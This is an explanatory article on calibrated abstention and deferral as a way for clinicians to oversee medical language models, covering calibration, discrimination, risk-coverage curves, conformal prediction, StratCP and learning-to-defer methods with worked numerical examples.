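# Calibrated abstention and deferral to clinicians as a way of overseeing medical AI

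## How a medical model hands a question to a clinician

Large language models, programs trained on large amounts of text to generate text, can read a radiology report, suggest a diagnosis or choose between treatments. Some of their answers are wrong, and a wrong answer is usually as fluent as a right one. Calibrated abstention and deferral is one proposal for using these models in medicine despite these errors. The model answers the questions it is likely to get right, and a clinician answers the rest.

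"Abstention" means that the model declines to answer all or part of a question. "Deferral" means that the model abstains and the question goes to a named recipient, usually a clinician, who decides. A hospital needs deferral because somebody has to treat the patient, but much of the research it would draw on measures only abstention.

### From the report to the clinician

A system for reading spinal MRI reports illustrates the steps in a handoff. In *Trustworthy and Practical AI for Healthcare*, Strong, Men and Noble (2024) asked a language model yes-or-no questions about 100 written reports, such as whether the patient has a given kind of narrowing at a given level of the lower spine. In one example, the report describes a narrowed opening that squeezes the right L5 nerve as it leaves the spine, but never uses the diagnostic term, foraminal stenosis. The model writes its best reason for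 the diagnosis, its best reason against it, and a probability of 60%.

Whether the model hands over a case depends on how far that probability is from 50%, since 3% is as definite a "no" as 97% is a "yes". Strong and colleagues double the distance to get a confidence score between 0 and 1, so that 60% scores 0.2 and 97% scores 0.94. If the score reaches a set threshold, the model's answer stands and no human looks at it. Otherwise, the case goes to a human along with the model's reasons for and against. With a threshold of 0.5, for example, a person would decide about the L5 nerve. The right threshold depends on how many cases people have time to review and how much error they will tolerate. In a pilot study, Strong and colleagues set it so that the 30 least certain of 540 test answers went to people.

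Some designs don't pass the reasons to the clinician. One example is learning to defer, a family of methods that trains the handover rule itself. Banerjee, Teso and Passerini (2023) point out in *Learning to Guide Human Experts via Personalized Large Language Models* that with these methods the expert decides deferred cases without help from the machine.

When a case is doubtful only because a fact is missing, the sensible step may be to ask for it. In *Decide, Ask, or Defer*, Yang and Wu (2026) let three current models choose whether to give a diagnosis, ask for one more item from the patient's record or pass the case to a clinician. They built 200 test states from 50 synthetic cases by revealing a quarter, half, three quarters or all of the evidence in each. In 137 of the 200, at least two models chose differently on identical evidence, so whether a case reaches a clinician can depend a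 good deal on which model the hospital uses. One model, Qwen, asked for more in half of the cases where it had already seen all the evidence.

Those models picked the action themselves, and it isn't clear that models do this well. In *Knowing When to Abstain*, Machcha, Yerra and colleagues (2026) removed key details from medical exam questions and added "abstain" as an answer option. When the model abstained, human annotators agreed in 71% of cases, but it abstained in only 13% of the cases where they thought it should. Selective prediction instead leaves the choice to a separate rule, which releases the model's answer only when a confidence score passes a threshold.

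### Ten answered questions

Suppose a model answers ten questions and gets six right and four wrong. An answer is right if it matches the reference label, which is the answer that the people running the test treat as correct. The table gives three alternative confidence scores for each answer, using invented numbers to keep the arithmetic short.

| Question | Model's answer | Graded score | Flat score | Inflated score |
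|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | right | 0.8 | 0.6 | 0.99 |
| 2 | right | 0.8 | 0.6 | 0.99 |
| 3 | right | 0.8 | 0.6 | 0.99 |
| 4 | right | 0.8 | 0.6 | 0.99 |
| 5 | wrong | 0.8 | 0.6 | 0.95 |
| 6 | right | 0.4 | 0.6 | 0.99 |
| 7 | right | 0.4 | 0.6 | 0.99 |
| 8 | wrong | 0.4 | 0.6 | 0.95 |
| 9 | wrong | 0.4 | 0.6 | 0.95 |
| 10 | wrong | 0.4 | 0.6 | 0.95 |

Take the graded score and a threshold of 0.7. The model answers questions 1 to 5 and a clinician gets 6 to 10. **Coverage** is the share of questions the model answers itself, here 50%. **Selective risk** is the error rate among those answers: one wrong out of five, or 20%, against 40% if the model had answered everything. In the notation of *Selective Classification for Deep Neural Networks* (2017), a function f gives the answer and a function g equals 1 where the model answers and 0 where it abstains. Coverage is then the average of g, and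 selective risk is the average error over the cases where g equals 1. (Papers differ in what they divide by. Yang and Wu count wrong answers against all cases, which would give 10% here.)

The model gets question 5 wrong, but its confidence score is above the threshold, so no clinician sees the question. It gets questions 6 and 7 right, but their scores are below the threshold, so a clinician answers them again unnecessarily. Raising the threshold reduces confidently wrong answers but increases unnecessary referrals, and lowering it does the reverse. At 0.3 the model answers every question and gets 40% wrong, while at 0.9 it answers none. (*Calibration of Self-Reported Confidence and Accuracy of Large Language Models* (Boie, Reis and colleagues, 2026) states that lowering the threshold reduces confidently wrong answers, which is backwards.) A hospital can set the error rate it will accept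 and choose the threshold that lets the model answer the most questions, or set the share of questions the model should answer and choose the threshold that gives the lowest error rate.

**Calibration** is agreement between stated confidence and how often answers are right. The graded score is perfectly calibrated because four of the five answers at 0.8 are right, as are two of the five at 0.4. The usual measure, expected calibration error, groups answers into bins by confidence, takes the gap in each bin between the average confidence and the share of right answers, and averages the gaps, weighted by the number of answers in each bin. The graded score has an expected calibration error of zero.

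The calibration error is also zero for the flat score, because all ten answers are scored 0.6 and six of them are right. But the score is useless for deciding which answers to release. A threshold of 0.5 releases all ten and a threshold of 0.7 releases none, and no threshold withholds the four wrong answers while releasing the six right ones. Yona, Geva and Matias (2026) use this case in *Hallucinations Undermine Trust; Metacognition is a Way Forward* to separate calibration from **discrimination**, which is how well a score ranks right answers above wrong ones.

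The standard measure of discrimination is AUROC, the area under the receiver operating characteristic curve. *What LLM Forecasters Know but Don't Say* (2026) explains it as how often you would win a bet that a randomly drawn right answer has higher confidence than a randomly drawn wrong one, with ties counting half. The ten questions make 24 such pairs. Under the graded score, the right answer has higher confidence in 12 pairs, equal confidence in 10 and lower confidence in 2, so AUROC is 17/24, or about 0.71. Under the flat score, every pair is a tie and AUROC is 0.5, the same as a coin flip.

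The inflated score ranks the answers correctly, but its values are too high. Its AUROC is 1, and a threshold of 0.97 would separate the right answers from the wrong ones. But anyone who takes the numbers at face value and sets the threshold at 0.9, hoping to keep errors under 10%, releases all ten answers, four of them wrong. The calibration error is 0.37. This fault is easier to repair than the flat score's, because rescaling the numbers against some labelled cases can correct them without changing the order of the answers, while no rescaling can give the flat score an order.

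In real models too, a score can rank errors well and still be poorly calibrated. *Mind the Gap* (Testoni and Calixto, 2025) tested ten open models on questions from eleven clinical specialties. With a score based on repeated answers, a small Llama model ranked its errors best but was among the worst calibrated. An accurate method can also have a score that identifies its errors poorly. In *Uncertainty-Aware Calibrated Clinical Text Classification with Large Language Models* (2025), the most accurate of four baseline methods had a score that identified its errors with an AUROC of only 0.584.

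A model must be good at telling its right answers from its wrong ones to hand over its errors without also withholding many correct answers. Yona and colleagues simulated a well-calibrated model that is wrong 25% of the time and has an AUROC of 0.71, the same as the graded score. To cut its errors to 5% by abstaining, it had to withhold 52% of its correct answers. At an AUROC of 0.85 it still withheld about 28%, and the share fell below 5% only at 0.95 or higher. The simulation concerns factual questions in general, but in a clinic each withheld correct answer would be a case that a doctor has to work through for no gain in accuracy.

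### Where the score comes from

The score has five common sources. The first is token probabilities. A model writes by giving a probability to each possible next token (a word or piece of a word), and the probability it gave to its own answer, such as the letter C in a multiple-choice question, can serve as the score. Some developers don't release these probabilities, so Machcha and colleagues had to leave OpenAI's reasoning models out of one of their comparisons.

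Stated confidence is a simpler measure, obtained by asking the model how certain it is on a scale from 0 to 100. This works with any model, but the ratings are often too high.

Measuring agreement among repeated answers takes more computing. The model answers the same question many times, with some randomness in the output, and the score is the share of answers that match. *Large Language Model Uncertainty Measurement and Calibration for Medical Diagnosis and Treatment*, by Savage, Wang and colleagues, used 15 runs per question. *How Uncertainty Estimation Scales with Sampling in Reasoning Models* (2026) points out that the score is coarse, since with ten runs it can only move in steps of a tenth.

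A separately trained estimator is a second model that learns from past questions to predict whether the first model's answer is right. *Deep Neural Network Benchmarks for Selective Classification* (2024) treats the confidence score as a function that can be learned separately from the answer.

A small classifier can be trained to turn a model's internal activations (the numbers inside the network while it produces an answer) into a probability. Strong and colleagues trained one, and in their pilot they used its probability, rather than the one the model wrote, to decide which cases went to people.

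The choice of confidence measure matters even within one model. *Token Probabilities to Mitigate Large Language Models Overconfidence in Answering Medical Questions* (Bentegeac, Le Guellec and colleagues, 2025) tested nine models from 2024 on 2,522 American medical licensing questions. GPT-4o's stated confidence and token probabilities were both fairly well calibrated, but token probability was better at separating its right answers from its wrong ones, with an AUROC of 0.87 compared with 0.70 for stated confidence. With the best threshold for each, stated confidence let through 26% of the wrong answers and token probability 13%. Token probability also let through more of the right answers.

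Those models have since been superseded, and newer ones are better calibrated. Boie and colleagues tested the stated confidence of several of them, including GPT-5 and Claude Sonnet 4.5, on 2,000 questions. Average calibration error was about 0.06 for both of these, compared with 0.127 for GPT-4o. The study did not measure discrimination, so its results don't show whether the newer models would hand the right cases to clinicians.

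### Why this counts as oversight

Clinicians cannot check every answer from a system that produces thousands, and they tire if they try. Strong and colleagues' main argument is that deferral lets the machine handle the routine majority of cases, so that clinicians can save their time and concentration for the few uncertain ones. The clinicians' answers also provide feedback. Each is a new label for a question on which the model's score was low, and developers can use it to train or recalibrate the model.

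Deferral misses errors in answers that score above the threshold. Question 5 in the table gets no review and no corrective label unless someone also audits a sample of the released answers. *Evaluating Large Language Model Raters for German Open-Response Clinical Questions* (2026) gives an example from models that grade clinical answers. Physicians declined to judge more often as the questions got harder, as instructed, while the two models that agreed best with the physicians never declined. When such a model is wrong, its verdict looks like any other, so nothing sends it to a physician.

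Papers on deferral often rest on an unstated premise that the clinician is more reliable than the model on the cases the model hands over. Yang and Wu's experiment does not test this premise, because each case ends when the model defers and nobody scores what the clinician would have answered. Selective risk does not measure it either, because it counts only the model's own answers.

In the table, the model alone got six of the ten questions right, including two of questions 6 to 10, which go to the clinician. If the clinician gets four of those five right, the pair scores eight. If she gets two right, the handover gains nothing, and if she gets only one right, the pair does worse than the model alone. If the model improves until it gets four of these five right, and the threshold is raised so that the same five still go to the clinician, she must get all five right to improve on the model's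 score.

Deferral should therefore be judged by the clinician's accuracy on the deferred cases, which may be hard for her as well, rather than by her average accuracy. The hope is for complementarity, meaning that the clinician and the model err on different cases, so that a good choice between them beats either alone. Strong and colleagues report complementarity in their pilot, where people who saw the model's reasons did better on average than the model alone and better than they had done without the reasons. The pilot is thin support, because the 20 participants were researchers with biomedical backgrounds, none a spine specialist, they judged 30 cases, and the model was small even for its time. Models now match or exceed human experts on many tasks, as Machcha and colleagues note, so complementarity needs to be checked again for each new model.

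### Four views and the facts that divide them

One view is that a model should hand over any case it is unsure of, and that safety mostly depends on setting a sound threshold for doing so. A second is that each case should go to whoever is more likely to be right about it, model or clinician, which makes the clinician's error rate as important as the model's. A third is that a model that is better than clinicians should decide alone, because handing over its hard cases would make care worse. A fourth is that a physician must stay responsible for the decision, whichever is more accurate.

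Part of this quarrel is about values, and more evidence will not end it. But the four also part over questions of fact:

- Does a model's uncertainty mark its mistakes, or do the worst errors come with high confidence?
- Can a model withhold only the doubtful part of an answer and still give the rest?
- Are clinicians right where the model is wrong?
- What do clinicians do with the cases they receive, especially when the model's own suggestion comes along?
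- How can anyone calibrate a model when the reference labels come from experts less accurate than the model?
- Does a threshold set in one hospital hold in another, or a year later?
- Would a panel of clinicians, a second model or a further test be a better recipient than one clinician?

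## The view that a model should hand over what it is unsure of

People who hold this view want medical AI to do what doctors already expect of each other, which is to stop and get help when they don't know. *Why the safest medical AI knows when not to answer* (KevinMD, 2026), written by a physician, counts not prescribing and not discharging among a doctor's most important decisions and calls for developers to build the same restraint into their tools. The idea predates medical chatbots. *Second opinion needed* (Kompa, Snoek and Beam, 2021) argued that developers often neglect the uncertainty of individual predictions, although estimating it could let a model abstain on cases where uncertainty is high.

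The main argument is that average accuracy is a poor guide to safety. Suppose a model reads scans from 1,000 patients, gets 950 right and recommends surgery for 100. If 30 of its 50 errors are among those 100 patients, 30% of its surgery recommendations are wrong, even though the model is 95% accurate. *Act or Defer*, a 2026 project from Harvard's Zitnik Lab, starts from the problem that errors can concentrate among the patients a hospital acts on. MGRI Blog's *Building Trust in Artificial Intelligence for Clinical Decision-Making* reports a comparison of two cancer-screening algorithms, both cleared by the US regulator, in which the one with better performance metrics was less safe under the strictest safety requirements.

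Supporters want a hospital to state an error budget, a cap on the share of wrong answers among those the model gives without review. The cap matters because a wrong answer can mislead the doctor who reads it. *Unanimously Wrong* (2026) cites a randomized trial in which diagnostic accuracy fell by 14 percentage points among physicians who saw erroneous suggestions from a language model.

Models do not keep to such a budget on their own. *LLMs (Almost) Never Abstain Under Medical Uncertainty* (2026) describes a test in which researchers deleted the correct option from medical multiple-choice questions and added "I abstain". The models rarely chose it, even when the researchers hid the question. So most methods use a separate rule to decide when to abstain. The oldest of these rules needs only a probability and a penalty for abstaining.

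### What a deferral costs

C. K. Chow, who worked on machines that read printed characters, published the classic rule for when to defer in 1970. The rule assigns no penalty to a right answer, a penalty of 1 to a wrong answer and a penalty of c, between 0 and 1, to a deferral. If the model's most likely answer has probability p of being right, the penalty for answering is 1 − p on average. The model should therefore defer when 1 − p is greater than c, which is when p is below 1 − c.

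In the table of ten questions, the graded score gives five answers 0.8 (four are right) and five answers 0.4 (two are right). If the penalty is 1 for an error and c = 0.3 for a deferral, the threshold is 0.7. The model then answers five questions with one error and defers the other five, for a total penalty of 1 + 5 × 0.3 = 2.5. Answering everything would give a total of 4, and deferring everything would give 3. If c is 0.1, the threshold rises to 0.9 and the model defers all ten questions, for a total of 1. If c is 0.5 or more, a model answering yes-or-no questions never defers, because its more probable answer always has a probability of at least 0.5.

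Some errors are also worse than others. The physician at KevinMD objects to tests that count a harmless omission and a potentially lethal invention as the same mistake. Chow's rule can account for this difference. If an error has a loss of L instead of 1, the expected loss from answering is L(1 − p) and the threshold becomes 1 − c/L. When c is 0.1, increasing L from 1 to 10 raises the threshold from 0.9 to 0.99.

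The rule is optimal only if p is the true probability, so the model must be calibrated. The rule also uses a fixed penalty c for deferring, which does not depend on the chance e that the clinician who receives the case is wrong about this particular patient. When that chance is included, the expected loss from deferring is c + e.

Suppose the model is 85% sure and c, the fixed loss for deferring, is 0.1. Answering has an expected loss of 0.15, so the model defers under Chow's rule. If the clinician gets cases like this wrong 3% of the time, deferring has an expected loss of 0.13 and is the better choice. If she gets them wrong 30% of the time, deferring has an expected loss of 0.40, more than twice that of letting the model answer, but the model still defers. Adding the clinician's average error rate to c would not correct this if she makes most of her errors on the cases that the model hands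 over.

Supporters can reply that the rule is practical because it doesn't depend on the clinician's accuracy. A hospital can set the threshold using labelled questions, without estimating its doctors' error rates, which would take years for rare and difficult cases.

A model may also need to decline for reasons other than uncertainty. *When silence is safer*, a review of studies on abstention in healthcare, distinguishes abstaining because confidence is low from abstaining because an answer could cause harm. For example, a model may be able to explain correctly how to stitch a deep cut, but someone who follows the explanation at home could be hurt. In Chow's terms, p is high here, so no threshold on p will prevent this harm. The review ends with a taxonomy of refusals and its own decision-theoretic account of abstention. It found that current models struggle to refuse inappropriate requests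 and that few benchmarks test abstention in realistic medical scenarios, where models do worse than in other fields. The methods below deal only with low confidence.

### The risk-coverage curve

Few hospitals could put a value on c. Most would find it easier to name an acceptable error rate, which is the starting point for selective classification (selective prediction where the answers are labels, such as diagnoses). Ran El-Yaniv and Yair Wiener set out the theory in 2010. They studied how much coverage a classifier must give up to reach a given error rate, and showed that under ideal conditions, with no noise in the labels, a classifier can sometimes guarantee zero errors on the cases it accepts.

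The trade-off is easiest to see as a curve that plots the error rate among the model's answers against coverage. The threshold starts so high that the model answers almost nothing, then is lowered step by step, with a point plotted at each step. For example, an invented model with no threshold answers 300 labelled questions and gets 60 wrong.

| Threshold | Questions answered | Coverage | Wrong answers | Selective risk |
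|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.95 | 50 | 17% | 1 | 2% |
| 0.90 | 100 | 33% | 4 | 4% |
| 0.80 | 150 | 50% | 9 | 6% |
| 0.70 | 200 | 67% | 17 | 8.5% |
| none | 300 | 100% | 60 | 20% |

A score that ranks errors well keeps the curve low until coverage is nearly complete. A score with no ranking ability gives a flat line, here at about 20%, because each threshold releases a random sample of the answers. The curve may not rise smoothly. If the few highest-scoring answers include some errors, raising the threshold discards right answers and keeps the wrong ones, so the error rate goes up.

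The same table shows that at a threshold of 0.80, the clinician would receive 150 questions. The model's own answers to 51 of these (34%) are wrong, compared with 6% of the answers it released. *Evaluating Large Language Model Raters for German Open-Response Clinical Questions* lists this concentration of errors among the deferred questions as one of the things that would establish whether abstention works as a safety mechanism, along with the curve and the benefit of the physician's review.

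### Testing a threshold before using it

Of the thresholds in the table that keep the error rate within the 10% limit, 0.70 covers the most questions, with an error rate of 8.5%. But that rate was measured on 200 answers, so the true rate may be above 10%.

Geifman and El-Yaniv dealt with this in *Selective Classification for Deep Neural Networks* by searching for a threshold whose error rate stays under the budget with a stated probability. On ImageNet, a standard collection of photographs, they could guarantee an error rate of 2% with 99.9% probability while still answering nearly 60% of the test images. (They counted an answer as right if the true label was among the model's top five guesses, which is generous.)

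*Learn then Test* (Angelopoulos, Bates and colleagues, 2021) gives a more general method. The user chooses the highest error rate they will accept, α, and the highest probability they will accept, δ, of picking a threshold that exceeds it. With both at 10%, the procedure has at most a one-in-ten chance of picking a threshold whose true error rate is over 10%.

The first step is to fix a set of candidate thresholds, here the four in the table. For each threshold, the hypothesis to reject is that the true error rate is above 10%. The second step is to calculate how surprising the results would be if that hypothesis were true. Each released answer is either right or wrong, so the number of wrong answers follows a binomial distribution, like the number of heads in a series of biased coin flips.

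At a threshold of 0.95, the model gave 50 answers and got one wrong. If its true error rate were 10%, the chance of no errors in 50 answers would be 0.9^50, or 0.0052, and the chance of exactly one would be 50 × 0.1 × 0.9^49, or 0.0286. Together they give a p-value of 0.034, and any true error rate above 10% would make a result this good even less likely. The same calculation gives 0.024 for 4 wrong out of 100, 0.060 for 9 out of 150 and 0.285 for 17 out of 200. So more than a quarter of the time, a model with a true error rate of exactly 10% would do at least as well as ours did at a threshold of 0.70.

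The third step corrects for having run several tests. Each test at the 10% level has up to a 10% chance of passing a threshold that should fail, so with four tests the chance of at least one such mistake could be as high as 40%. The problem is far worse with the grids of 1,001 thresholds that Angelopoulos and colleagues used. The simplest correction, Bonferroni's, divides δ by the number of tests. This lowers the limit for each p-value from 0.10 to 0.025, and only the threshold of 0.90 passes.

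Fixed sequence testing is less conservative than Bonferroni. The user orders the thresholds before looking at the data, usually from the strictest down, then tests each threshold at the full 10% level and stops at the first failure. In the example, 0.95, 0.90 and 0.80 pass and 0.70 fails, so the hospital uses 0.80. The model then answers half of the questions, instead of the third that Bonferroni allowed. No further correction is necessary because the procedure can only certify a bad threshold if it passes the first bad one in the order, which happens with a probability of at most 10%.

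These tests need a lot of labelled data. Even a model that makes no mistakes must give 22 answers above the threshold before it can pass a 10% budget at this level, since 0.9^22 is the first power of 0.9 below 0.1. A 5% budget takes 45 correct answers with no errors, and a 1% budget takes 230. If no threshold passes, the procedure doesn't return one, and the hospital has to send every question to a clinician or accept more errors.

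The recipe also works for numerical predictions. In one example, Angelopoulos and colleagues predicted the yearly medical spending of American households. They trained a second model to estimate the error of each prediction, and abstained when the expected error was large. *Unanimously Wrong* applies this kind of guarantee to medical questions. Its method, ProbeGuard, calculates the score from how several rounds of answers converge on a consensus, because a unanimous answer can reflect either knowledge or a shared misconception.

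A certificate of this kind limits confidently wrong answers but does not eliminate them. A 10% error budget still allows up to one released answer in ten to be wrong. The tests also assume that the labelled questions are independent draws from the same population as the future ones. *PathoSafe*, a study of microscope images of pathogens, shows that this assumption can fail even within one data set. When the researchers repeatedly re-divided their data, a certificate that treated every cell as independent, although the images came in clusters, held in only 20% of the divisions.

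### When the answer is a list

Conformal prediction gives a list of possible answers, long enough to contain the right one at a chosen frequency. A long list is a sign of doubt. *A Gentle Introduction to Conformal Prediction and Distribution-Free Uncertainty Quantification* (Angelopoulos and Bates, 2021) describes the most common version, split conformal prediction, which needs only the model's probabilities and a set of labelled cases not used in training.

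Suppose there are 99 such cases and the lists should contain the right answer 90% of the time.

1. For each case, compute a score equal to one minus the probability the model gave to the right answer. If it gave the right diagnosis 0.8, the score is 0.2. A high score means that the model was badly wrong.
2. Sort the 99 scores and take the one at position (99 + 1) × 0.9, which is the 90th smallest. Say it is 0.75.
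3. For a new patient, list every answer whose own score would be 0.75 or less, which means every answer with a probability of at least 0.25.

For a patient with breathlessness, a model might assign probabilities of 0.62 to pneumonia, 0.27 to a clot in the lung and 0.11 to heart failure, and list the first two as possible diagnoses. For a second patient, with a probability of 0.90 for pneumonia, it would list only pneumonia.

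The guarantee assumes exchangeability, meaning that the new case and the 99 old ones are equally likely to have come in any order. The new case's score is then equally likely to take any of the 100 places in the ranking. In 90 of those places it is no higher than the cut-off, and the right answer is on the list. The 90% guarantee holds even if the model's probabilities are noise, but the lists then have to be so long that they are useless.

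A hospital can turn these lists into a handover rule by releasing the answer when the list has one entry and deferring otherwise. *Implementing Trust in Non-Small Cell Lung Cancer Diagnosis* uses this rule for a model that tells two types of lung cancer apart on tissue slides, so a list with both types on it counts as abstention. *No Need for Learning to Defer?* (2025) notes that the score used here can also produce an empty list when a case is ambiguous. If the cut-off were 0.25 and the model spread its probability evenly over five diagnoses, none of them would qualify. Those patients should go to the clinician as well, because an empty list is not a reason for confidence.

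Even when 90% of all lists contain the right answer, fewer than 90% of the one-entry lists may be right. Two-way questions like the lung cancer one show why. Suppose 600 of 1,000 patients get a list with both types on it. Those 600 lists are always right, since there is no third possibility. Set coverage of 90% allows 100 misses in total, so if no list is empty, all 100 fall among the 400 patients with a single answer. A quarter of the released answers are then wrong, even though the 90% guarantee still holds.

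Set coverage is an average over all patients, so the sets that contain the right answer can be concentrated among the deferred cases. The hospital needs to know the error rate among patients whose answers nobody checks. Angelopoulos and Bates make the same distinction, and for accuracy among released answers they go back to a threshold with a binomial test instead of a conformal set.

### Separate guarantees for the two groups

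StratCP, the method in *Act or Defer*, gives one guarantee for the patients the hospital acts on and another for the patients it defers. The method works on top of an existing model without retraining it, and needs labelled cases from where the hospital will use it.

For the first group, StratCP controls the false discovery rate, which is the expected share of wrong predictions among the selected patients. Each new patient gets a p-value, which is small when few of the model's wrong answers on the labelled cases scored as high as that patient's prediction. A standard correction for multiple tests then sets the cut-off. If the labelled and new groups are about the same size, the cut-off is near the lowest score at which the number of wrong answers above it in the labelled group is at most 5% of the number of new patients above it.

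The other patients are deferred, each with a conformal list. They were deferred because the model was uncertain about them, so a cut-off calibrated on all patients would make their lists too short. StratCP therefore applies its selection rule to the labelled cases as well, and calibrates the lists only on those it would have deferred. With a 95% target, the list then contains the right answer for 95% of the deferred patients, rather than 95% of all patients.

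A plain conformal list for diabetic eye disease could contain "none" and "severe" but not the grades in between. To make the lists more useful to a doctor, StratCP has an optional step that reorders the candidates so that conditions with similar severity or treatment appear together, then calibrates the reordered lists to the same target.

Ying Jin, Intae Moon and Marinka Zitnik tested the method on retinal photographs, with RETFound as the underlying model, and on slides of brain tumours, with UNI. The tasks listed in mims-harvard's code repository, *StratCP*, range from predicting whether a brain tumour carries a mutation in the IDH genes to distinguishing 30 tumour subtypes and 39 eye conditions.

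The main comparison is with standard conformal prediction. In *From predictions to error-controlled decisions*, Jin, Moon and Zitnik counted a patient as a confident call for this baseline when the list had one entry, which is the rule from the lung cancer example. With a 5% budget, the two methods compared as follows.

| Task | Measure | StratCP | Standard conformal |
|---|---|---|---|
| 39 eye conditions | Patients selected | 119.2 | 97.5 |
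| 39 eye conditions | Share wrong among them | 4.8% | 4.0% |
| IDH mutation | Share wrong among "mutant" calls | 4.6% | 9.6% |

The last row shows the gap between set coverage and single-answer accuracy in real data. Standard conformal prediction made almost twice as many errors among its mutant calls as the error limit allowed. On the eye conditions it stayed within the limit but was too conservative, acting on about 22 fewer patients than StratCP. The researchers also tried to identify glioma patients who would survive at least 18 months. StratCP was correct for 95.4% of the patients it selected, compared with 77.7% for a rule that relied on the model's top prediction. Standard conformal selection found about 2 such patients, while StratCP found about 37.

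The brain tumour work has the most practical application. Pathologists usually confirm these diagnoses with molecular tests, but they could diagnose from an ordinary stained slide when StratCP is confident enough. Jin and colleagues estimate that this would save about 8.7 laboratory days and $1,650 for each case of the most common aggressive type, or about $12.5 million a year across the United States. These figures are projections, and the team lists a prospective trial as future work.

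*Act or Defer*, a later version for electronic health records, applies the method to predictions such as length of stay and pancreatic cancer. The gains were largest for the rarer and higher-stakes classes. This fits the argument about average accuracy, since an average hides how a model does on rare classes.

StratCP's guarantee for the patients acted on is weaker in one way than the one from Learn then Test. A false discovery rate of 5% is an average over many repetitions, so the share of errors in any one batch of patients can be higher. Learn then Test limits the chance that the chosen threshold has a true error rate over the budget. Neither guarantee applies to individual patients. Jin and colleagues call StratCP's guarantee "per-patient error control", which overstates it, because a group can meet a 5% budget while one recognisable kind of patient within it has an error rate of 20%.

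All of these models also choose from a fixed list of labels, which a language model writing a paragraph of advice does not have. Researchers have adapted conformal methods to filter a language model's individual claims instead, but the adapted methods provide a different guarantee.

For deferred patients, the guarantee covers only the list, not the diagnosis later chosen from it. In the brain tumour example, a deferred patient gets a molecular test that nearly settles the diagnosis, so handing over the uncertain cases is clearly sensible. If a doctor chose badly from the list instead, every figure in the table above would stay the same.

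## The view that each case should go to whoever is more likely to be right

StratCP's guarantees do not depend on who receives the deferred cases. A second group of researchers argues that the deferral rule should take the recipient into account, because a model's uncertainty does not justify deferring a case if the clinician is even more likely to get it wrong. Dvijotham, Winkens and colleagues (2022) write in *Enhancing the reliability and accuracy of AI-enabled diagnosis via complementarity-driven deferral*, "Optimal care requires deference to the diagnostic opinion that is most likely correct."

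Let p be the model's chance of being right on a case, q the clinician's chance on the same case, and c the burden of asking her, as a fraction of the harm from an error. The model should defer when q − p is greater than c. If c is 0.05 and the model is 70% sure, the case goes to the clinician only if her chance of being right is above 75%. Chow's rule would base the decision on the model's 70% without considering the clinician's chance of being right.

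### A thousand cases

A clinician can improve the results of a model that is more accurate than she is overall. Suppose a model answers 1,000 questions and is confident about 800 of them. It gets 768 of those right (96%), along with 132 of the 200 it is unsure about (66%), for a total of 900. A clinician who is right 80% of the time on every kind of question would get only 800 right on her own. But if she answers the 200 the model is unsure about, she gets 160 of them right, and the total rises to 928.

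But if the clinician is right on only 60% of the unsure cases, she gets 120 right, and the total falls to 888, 12 fewer than the model gets alone. To break even, she must match the model's 66% accuracy on those cases. With a penalty of 0.05 for each case she is asked about, she needs 71%.

Her accuracy on the other 800 cases doesn't change this. Suppose she would get 790 of them right. Her overall accuracy would then be 91%, slightly better than the model's, but handing her the cases the model is unsure about would still lower the number of right answers to 888. If asking her carried no penalty, she should instead take the cases the model is confident about, where she would add 22 right answers. With a penalty of 0.05 per case, even that isn't worthwhile, because her accuracy on those cases is less than three percentage points higher than the model's.

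The benefit also shrinks as the model improves. In the next table, the clinician is again right 80% of the time, and the model's accuracy on the 200 unsure cases increases while everything else stays the same.

| Model's accuracy on the unsure cases | Right if the model answers everything | Right if the clinician takes the 200 | Gain from handing over |
|---|---|---|---|
| 66% | 900 | 928 | 28 |
| 73% | 914 | 928 | 14 |
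| 80% | 928 | 928 | 0 |
| 87% | 942 | 928 | −14 |

The third column never changes because the clinician's answers replace the model's, so any improvement in the model on those 200 cases has no effect. A hospital that kept its old threshold through several upgrades could move down the rows of this table without noticing, because the error rate among the released answers, which it would normally monitor, is 4% in every row.

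The clinician's 60% average can also hide differences between groups of cases. Suppose the clinician gets 85 of 100 right in one half of the unsure cases, where examining the patient helps, and 35 of 100 in the other half, where the answer depends on a faint shadow in an image. The model gets 66 right in each half. Handing over only the first half gives 768 + 85 + 66 = 919 correct, which is better than either using the model alone or handing over all 200. The model is equally unsure about both halves, so its confidence score cannot separate them, and the rule must also use information about the clinician.

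### Training the rule and the model together

Madras, Pitassi and Zemel (2017), in *Predict Responsibly*, proposed "learning to defer". Their example is a model that detects melanoma but is poor at spotting the kind without pigment. A model trained to abstain when unsure would pass those cases to a doctor, but if the doctor is even worse at them, the model should answer despite its doubt. For illnesses the doctor knows well, the model should defer more readily than its own uncertainty would suggest.

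The method builds this into the loss, the quantity that training tries to make small. Write s = 1 for a case the model passes on and s = 0 for one it answers. The loss for each case is then

(1 − s) × (model's loss) + s × (clinician's loss + c).

Madras and colleagues prove that this is equivalent to a fixed penalty like Chow's if the clinician's loss is the same on every case. When her reliability varies, the part of the network that sets s needs the patient's data as input, as well as the model's score. The same mechanism can limit the harm from a biased doctor, because the model learns to defer fewer patients from the group that the doctor treats worse.

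Madras and colleagues tested the method on health insurance records and on records of criminal defendants. In place of the human, they used a second neural network that had information the model lacked. In one experiment they reversed 30% of this stand-in's answers for one group (men in the health data, younger people in the other), which made it less accurate overall than the model. The trained rule passed it fewer cases from the group where it was unreliable. On the defendant data, the best combinations were more accurate than either the model or the stand-in alone, but the stand-in's extra information was whether the defendants had reoffended violently, which gave away the answer for some of them. The results show that the mechanism works, but they are little evidence of how much it would improve accuracy in a clinic.

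A loss that counts errors is hard to train on, because the count changes in jumps while training adjusts a network in small steps. In *Consistent Estimators for Learning to Defer to an Expert*, Mozannar and Sontag (2020) introduced a smooth substitute and proved that it is consistent, meaning that with enough data and a flexible enough network, minimising the substitute also minimises the original loss. The network can choose "defer" as one more class alongside the diagnoses. On each training case, the substitute loss rewards the network for putting weight on the correct diagnosis, and also on "defer" if the clinician got that case right.

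This produces the comparative rule because the average loss is lowest when each output is proportional to how often it is rewarded. Suppose that patients have pneumonia with a probability of 0.66 and heart failure with a probability of 0.34, and that clinicians diagnose such patients correctly 80% of the time. The outputs for "pneumonia", "heart failure" and "defer" are then in the ratio 0.66 to 0.34 to 0.80, or about 0.37, 0.19 and 0.44 when scaled to add up to one. "Defer" is the largest, so the case goes to the clinician. If clinicians are right only 60% of the time, the outputs become 0.41, 0.21 and 0.38, and the network answers "pneumonia". The network switches between answering and deferring when clinicians' accuracy is 66%, as it did in the thousand cases.

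Consistency is a guarantee that assumes unlimited data and unrestricted networks. *Mastering Multiple-Expert Routing* (2025) points out that, with the limited networks people actually train, minimising the early loss functions may fail to find a flawless combination of model and rule even when the network could represent one. Later losses fix this.

### The records it needs

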